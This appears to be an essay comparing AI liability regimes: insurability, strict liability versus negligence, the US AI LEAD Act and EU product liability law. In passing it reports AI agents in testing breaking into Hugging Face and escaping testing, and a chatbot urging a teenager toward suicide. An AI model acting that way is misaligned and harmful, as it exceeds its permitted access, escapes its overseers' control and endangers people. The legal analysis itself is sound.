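A liability rule works badly if companies cannot insure against it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about companies being unable to insure against AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing liability policies already provide "silent" cover, which doesn't mention AI but would pay if AI caused a covered loss. A few insurers also sell "affirmative" cover, which expressly covers AI losses. Cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, and Abraham and Sharkey expect AI cover to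 grow similarly.

Insurers have been moving away from silent cover. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the news site The Information reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. These approvals weaken the claim that businesses already have cover, though the figure doesn't measure how many policies now contain an exclusion.

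It may weaken the longer-term forecast less, because a company that loses silent cover has a reason to buy affirmative cover. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers were nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s because they couldn't assess the risk, and precautions such as multi-factor authentication became standard as a result. AI insurers would need similar precautions to ask for, and few yet exist for the most capable models.

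If Abraham and Sharkey are right, though, their forecast supports strict liability as much as negligence, because Logue makes insurability a condition of enterprise liability and a working insurance market would meet that condition. Abraham and Sharkey recommend judging insurability separately for each kind of harm, so that doubts about insuring one kind need not limit liability for bodily injury and property damage.

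### Geistfeld's objection to paying twice

Geistfeld raises a different insurance problem, which would remain even if every insurer wanted to sell AI cover. Many people injured by an AI product already have health insurance. If the company is strictly liable, its liability insurer pays for losses that the victim's own policy covers. The company adds the cost of its insurance to the product's price, so the people the rule protects pay for two policies against the same injury. Strict liability would greatly increase the number of injuries covered twice. Geistfeld accepts that it might also make products safer than negligence would, because negligence is hard to prove, but he thinks the public could still lose if the extra insurance costs more than the extra safety is worth.

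This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a product causes injuries averaging $100 per user each year, nobody can prove fault, and the users' own insurance covers everything. That insurance costs $1.10 for every dollar it pays out, so users pay $110 each. Now suppose strict liability reduces injuries by a tenth, to $90, but liability insurance costs $1.80 for every dollar that reaches a victim, which is roughly what the 1987 RAND figure for legal fees implies.

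| Who pays for the injuries | Losses per user | Cost per dollar paid out | Users pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own insurance | $100 | $1.10 | $110 |
| Company, through the courts | $90 | $1.80 | $162 |
| Company, through an administrative fund | $90 | $1.25 | $112.50 |

The $162 assumes that health insurers get their money back and reduce their premiums. If they don't, users pay another $99 for their own coverage, and those who are injured collect twice. Even with full repayment, strict liability in the courts would have to reduce injuries by about 39 percent before users came out ahead. But the calculation leaves out pain and grief, which health insurance doesn't cover. Including them would make each prevented injury worth more.

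MER avoids much of this because the fund reimburses the other insurers, so no one should collect twice, and victims don't need lawyers to prove a defect. If that brought the cost down to the hypothetical $1.25 in the last row, a 12 percent reduction in injuries would be enough. Reimbursement has its own costs, however, and Geistfeld could ask why a manufacturer's fund should handle a hospital bill that a health insurer could have paid more cheaply. Abraham and Rabin answer that paying gives the manufacturer an incentive to prevent injuries. Geistfeld's objection is therefore much stronger against judges who extend strict liability case by case than against a statutory fund. How strong it is against the fund depends on how much the fund would reduce injuries, which Abraham and Rabin do not estimate.

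Geistfeld had already differed with Abraham and Rabin over automated vehicles. In a 2017 article in the *California Law Review*, he proposed that an automated vehicle count as reasonably safe in design if it was at least twice as safe as a conventional one. A court could apply this benchmark using only crash rates, without comparing lines of software. But if conventional cars caused ten serious injuries per hundred million miles, a manufacturer whose cars caused five would meet the standard, and liability for design would give it no reason to reach four. Abraham and Rabin find this weakness in fault standards generally. Under MER, the manufacturer would pay for all five injuries. The benchmark would also become harder to use as conventional cars disappeared.

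The reason for tolerating some crashes also applies beyond cars. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, explains it by comparing AI safety measures with an airbag. A manufacturer designs an airbag to inflate under certain physical conditions. If it does and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag hasn't malfunctioned. Developers typically give AI safety measures goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so every crash and every harmful output departs from what the developer intended. Under the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, each would be a malfunction that triggers strict liability, however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on measures meant to reduce harm.

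### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, focuses on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. He defends negligence as the main basis of liability for their developers, and several of his reasons don't apply to cars.

Misuse is one problem with a general rule of strict liability. A model that teaches programming well might teach a beginner enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and the rule would make the developer pay for the theft. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject that result. He makes a similar point about changes that other people make to a model. If a university carelessly adapts one to diagnose rare diseases and a patient is misdiagnosed, the university should normally be liable, and the original developer should be liable only if it had reason to expect carelessness. Because a foundation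 model has so many uses, its developer cannot foresee or easily insure against all of these risks. Courts have cited the same difficulty in refusing to hold makers of sound components liable for the defective products that others built with them.

He objects more generally that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, although it earns only a fraction of the benefit. Suppose users ask a million questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $1 to the user and earns the developer one cent, but one answer helps someone harm himself, at a cost of $500,000. Together, the answers do $1 million of good and $500,000 of harm. But under strict liability the developer would earn $10,000 and owe $500,000, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it would owe nothing if answering was justified.

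Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would correct this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about whether the model should answer, because the developer receives the money either way. The government would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and he doubts that it could or should.

Negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell which answers and releases were justified. Ramakrishnan concedes that mistakes and legal costs will make developers too cautious under negligence as well, though judges can dismiss weak claims early by ruling that there was no duty or no breach. Weil's objection that courts rarely examine whether a product should have been released at all is harder to answer, because Ramakrishnan's argument depends on courts doing so.

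He also considers Weil's narrower idea of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The *Restatement (Third)* also excludes activities in common use, and dangerous capabilities may soon be widespread. A legislature could override both obstacles, but it would still have to decide which AI systems count as abnormally dangerous. A system that can attack a power grid on its own looks abnormally dangerous, while one that finds flaws in computer code helps both attackers and defenders.

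Ramakrishnan thinks product liability leaves too much out. It generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it doesn't cover models used only inside a company, stolen models, or many openly released ones. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Negligence can in principle cover all of these situations, but it also has gaps, and Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to close them.

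The first gap is that negligence law allows recovery for purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person performed them. Hugging Face might also need that change to recover its losses, if a court treated them as purely economic.

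The other gap concerns proof. When a chatbot urges a teenager to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan thinks the behavior should be enough to get the case to a jury, without expert evidence about what the developer did wrong. He calls this a behavioral malfunction doctrine. In its stronger form, the developer would have to prove it took reasonable care. Either version brings negligence closer to strict liability in practice in the most shocking cases, but a plaintiff harmed by a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would still have to prove fault. One of his possible definitions of a malfunction is behavior contrary to the developer's own specific intentions, which resembles the definition Geistfeld criticizes. But Ramakrishnan would use it to let a jury infer carelessness, and a careful developer could still win.

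Sharkey argues that lawsuits produce information. Drug companies keep studying their products after approval partly because patients can sue, and she expects AI developers to respond the same way. Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits will instead discourage developers from investigating risks, because doing so creates evidence for future plaintiffs. The drug example doesn't settle the matter, since federal law separately requires drug companies to monitor their products and update their warnings. Ramakrishnan concludes that frontier AI needs regulators, or neutral experts, with the power to make sure developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

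### US law at the end of 2026

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law that courts often follow. It began a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, and Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan lead the drafting as its reporters. The institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* limits the project to bodily injury and property damage, and describes it as a set of principles because there are too few court decisions to restate. Geistfeld told Ballard Spahr that the aim is to determine "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". That aim leaves little room for a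 fund like MER, which Congress would have to create.

Abraham and Sharkey are both listed as participants in the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, as are lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The Institute says advisers and members met on June 26, 2026, to discuss a draft. Only members and participants can access the project's documents, and a draft represents the Institute's position only after the membership approves it at an annual meeting.

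Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a more direct proposal, the AI LEAD Act, on September 29, 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could then sue in federal court. PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Claimants would need to prove their case on the balance of probabilities, but a court could treat a breach of safety law as a defect and, after some incidents, let a jury infer a defect.

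The bill would also make deployers liable for misuse and limit a developer's strict liability where a deployer had made a major unauthorized change. This would address part of Ramakrishnan's worry about downstream alterations. A claim that depends on a sale would still seem not to cover harm from a model that escapes during testing. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so states could adopt stronger protections.

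Senators Peter Welch and Angus King also joined as cosponsors in March 2026. In mid-2026, Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as its latest action. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

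## The European Union's product liability reform and withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Union has already made the main change that the AI LEAD Act would make in the United States. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, but victims still have to prove a defect, which MER would not require.

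### What the directive covers

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, but it doesn't cover information, so a publisher isn't liable under it for the contents of an e-book. The text doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer counts as software or information. If an app miscalculates a dose, the software has failed, but a developer might argue that bad medical advice written in prose is only information. Kroet (2025), in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, reports that a study by the Parliament's research service pointed to problems if large language models such as ChatGPT fall outside product liability law.

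The directive also does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

Victims can claim against the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component. In the earlier example of the drug-dosing app, the patient could sue the start-up and, if the model was defective, its developer too. They would be jointly liable, and whichever paid could seek a contribution from the other. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative is also liable. A firm that puts its own brand on someone else's product counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this matters to companies that resell AI agents. The hospital using the app would not be liable under the directive, though it could become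 liable if it substantially modified the app and put it back into service.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, which rules out companies such as Hugging Face. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so someone whose AI agent wastes her savings would need a different legal claim. For the harms it covers, the directive is more generous than MER because it includes property damage and forbids member states to cap what a company owes.

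### An injury nobody can explain

Suppose a robot that moves stock around a supermarket turns suddenly and knocks down a customer, breaking her hip. Its logs record the command to turn, but neither the manufacturer nor any outside expert can work out why the software issued it.

Under the directive, the customer must prove her injury, a defect in the robot, and a causal link between them. Medical records and the shop's cameras may establish the injury and much of the causal link, but the defect is harder to prove. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large may expect. She doesn't have to propose a better design, as she might in the United States, and the court must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior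 "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Read alone, that sentence comes close to enterprise liability, but it appears in a passage on how to assess defects, so the customer must still prove one.

She can start by asking the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must do so once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, but only as far as disclosure is necessary and proportionate. The evidence could include test results and reports of similar accidents. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present technical material in a form she can understand. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective.

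Suppose it does comply, and the documents explain nothing. She has three other ways to a presumption of defect:

- She can show that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Failing to keep logs that the law requires would also count.
- She can show that an obvious malfunction injured her during ordinary use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that drives into someone standing still seems similar, though the manufacturer might reply that it was swerving to avoid a child.
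- She can argue that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then has to show only that a defect is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard.

The last of these matters most when nobody knows the cause. National courts often require a high degree of probability. If her expert found four similar unexplained turns by robots of the same model and put the chance of a defect at about 60 percent, that evidence might fail under the ordinary standard in some countries but succeed here. The court can presume causation on the same terms. The second route resembles Ramakrishnan's behavioral malfunction doctrine, except that he would let a jury infer carelessness, while the directive presumes a defect.

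The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that its robots hit people far less often than workers pushing trolleys do, and argue that the public cannot expect perfection. It could also use the development risk defense, which protects a company that proves the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. Being unable to explain the robot's turn afterwards doesn't prove that more testing would have missed the defect. Courts will have to decide whether the "defect" is the particular error, which nobody could have found, or the system's general tendency to make such errors, which engineers knew about.

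A member state can keep an existing rule that denies companies this defense, or remove it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. Companies still have other defenses, including that the defect arose after the sale. They can't use that one if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control.

MER covers only road vehicles, but a fund on the same terms for robots would make the customer's case much shorter. She would have to show only that the robot's operation injured her and what her losses were. Neither the robot's safety record nor the state of scientific knowledge would matter. But the fund would limit what she received. The pedestrian who lost $400,000 in wages above MER's cap could recover all of it under a law like the directive if she proved a defect.

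The directive doesn't stop member states from creating compensation schemes, and some already compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective. A state could presumably set up a fund like MER's for AI. But it probably couldn't make the fund an exclusive remedy, because victims of defective products must keep their uncapped claims. Manufacturers would then pay for the fund without the protection from lawsuits that MER offers.

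### National laws and the December deadline

The new directive entered into force on December 8, 2024, and according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until December 9, 2026, to implement it in national law. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. If the supermarket's robot went on sale in November 2026, the 1985 directive would still govern an accident in 2030. But a software update that substantially changed the robot could bring it under the new rules, because the new directive treats such a product as new.

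Austria is late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that consultation on the Austrian draft had closed on November 12 and that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a country passes its implementing law, victims there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but that may not be enough to create a new presumption or extend liability to software.

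### The proposal to make fault easier to prove

Under product liability law, the supermarket is not liable because it neither made nor modified the robot. Most victims of discrimination or financial loss cannot claim under that law either. In September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a second law for these cases, the *AI Liability Directive*. It would have kept each country's own rules on fault and helped victims meet them. It would have covered any type of victim, including companies, and any type of damage that national law recognized.

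The Commission wanted to address two problems of proof. The first was access to information. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category defined in the EU's AI Act that includes certain systems used in hiring and credit scoring. A victim could have sought such an order before suing if her claim was plausible and the company had already refused her request for the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

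The second problem was proving that a person's mistake caused the AI's behavior. Suppose the robot's instructions limited it to aisles closed to shoppers, and the supermarket ran it in an open one. The injured customer would have had to prove that the supermarket broke a duty meant to prevent such injuries, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's behavior, and that this behavior injured her. The court could then have presumed that the breach led to the sudden turn. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if proving the link was excessively difficult.

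If the supermarket and the manufacturer had both followed every rule, the proposal would have given her nothing. It also excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticizes this exclusion because people often rely on such advice without checking it. A doctor who accepts a faulty AI diagnosis is an example.

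The Commission had also considered adding strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI uses with a particular risk profile. Consumer organizations, academic institutions and members of the public strongly supported that combination in the consultation, but most businesses called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission chose to ease the burden of proof first and reconsider strict liability five years after member states had implemented the law.

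### Why the Commission withdrew it

That review never took place. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would assess whether to present another proposal or take a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that some proposals on the withdrawal list had been stuck for years. The Commission approved the withdrawal on July 16, and its notice, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), appeared on October 6.

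Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also justified the withdrawal by saying the directive would have led member states to "apply the rules in different ways", as Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. Her objection had some basis, because the proposal left the definition of fault to national law and let countries keep rules more favorable to victims. But withdrawing it left those differences in place. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was leading the Parliament's work on the directive, made this point when he called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave AI companies with 27 national systems.

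Industry groups said the new product liability directive already dealt with the problem, while consumer groups wanted the extra rules in the AI Liability Directive. Verfassungsblog argues that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. The proposal would have helped victims obtain evidence, but companies would still have needed advice on each country's tort law.

Some politicians suspected American pressure behind the withdrawal, which the Commission announced just after an AI summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance criticized European regulation. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the Parliament, sued the Commission in 2025 for access to its documents on the decision. According to Verfassungsblog, US opposition may have played a part, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May 2025, the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature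 and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's page tracking the proposal's progress.

### The Parliament's earlier plan for strict liability

In October 2020 the Parliament had asked the Commission for something closer to enterprise liability. Its resolution, which Voss drafted, called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, backed by compulsory insurance. Operators of other systems would have been liable only for fault. The proposed rules would have capped payments for a high-risk system at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage and some economic losses.

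The plan shared MER's most important feature: victims of high-risk systems would not have had to prove a defect. But it would have made operators pay. An operator is mainly the business that runs the system and benefits from it, such as the supermarket, although the resolution also included some firms that keep supplying a system with data and support. Abraham and Rabin chose the manufacturer because it controls the design. A supermarket can keep its robot away from shoppers, but it can't rewrite the software, so liability would improve the design only if supermarkets bought safer robots or bargained for better ones. Verfassungsblog adds that strict liability could be disproportionate for users with no technical expertise.

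Andrea Bertolini, a private law scholar at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, again recommended strict liability for high-risk AI in a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. He would make a single operator responsible to the victim, who would then have one firm to claim from, as under MER. His proposal also shares MER's weakness when that firm depends on a much larger model developer.

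| Scheme | Who pays | What the victim proves, besides her losses | Limit on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2024/2853 | Makers of products and components, and some importers and sellers | A defect that caused the harm, with some presumptions | None |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Whoever was at fault | Fault, and harm from the AI's output | Set by national law |
| Parliament's 2020 plan, for high-risk AI | Operators | Harm from the system's operation | €2 million for death or injury |
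| MER | Vehicle manufacturers, through a fund | Injury from the vehicle's operation | Caps on wages, injury and death payments |

### The dispute in October 2026

The AI agents that escaped from testing in 2026 revived the argument over the directive. On October 22, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over liability in a Parliament debate. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody calls innovative and whose manufacturer has to pay. She asked for a liability act that would also cover testing and development.

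Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, accused the Greens and Socialists of "screaming for more regulation" and said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Virkkunen had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before. The Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026, so Kokalari's side can reasonably argue that Europe should use those powers before adding to them. The division doesn't exactly follow party lines. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, names Voss, who is also from the centre-right, among the members who see gaps in the law.

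The AI Act aims to prevent harm and lets regulators fine companies, but fines don't compensate the people or businesses harmed. The product liability directive does compensate people, but not companies, and only after a product has reached the market or entered service. The AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 would have filled part of this gap, since companies could have used it and it did not depend on a sale, but they would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault. Reviving that proposal would therefore not be enough if van Sparrentak wants AI developers to pay for accidents during testing even when nobody can show carelessness.
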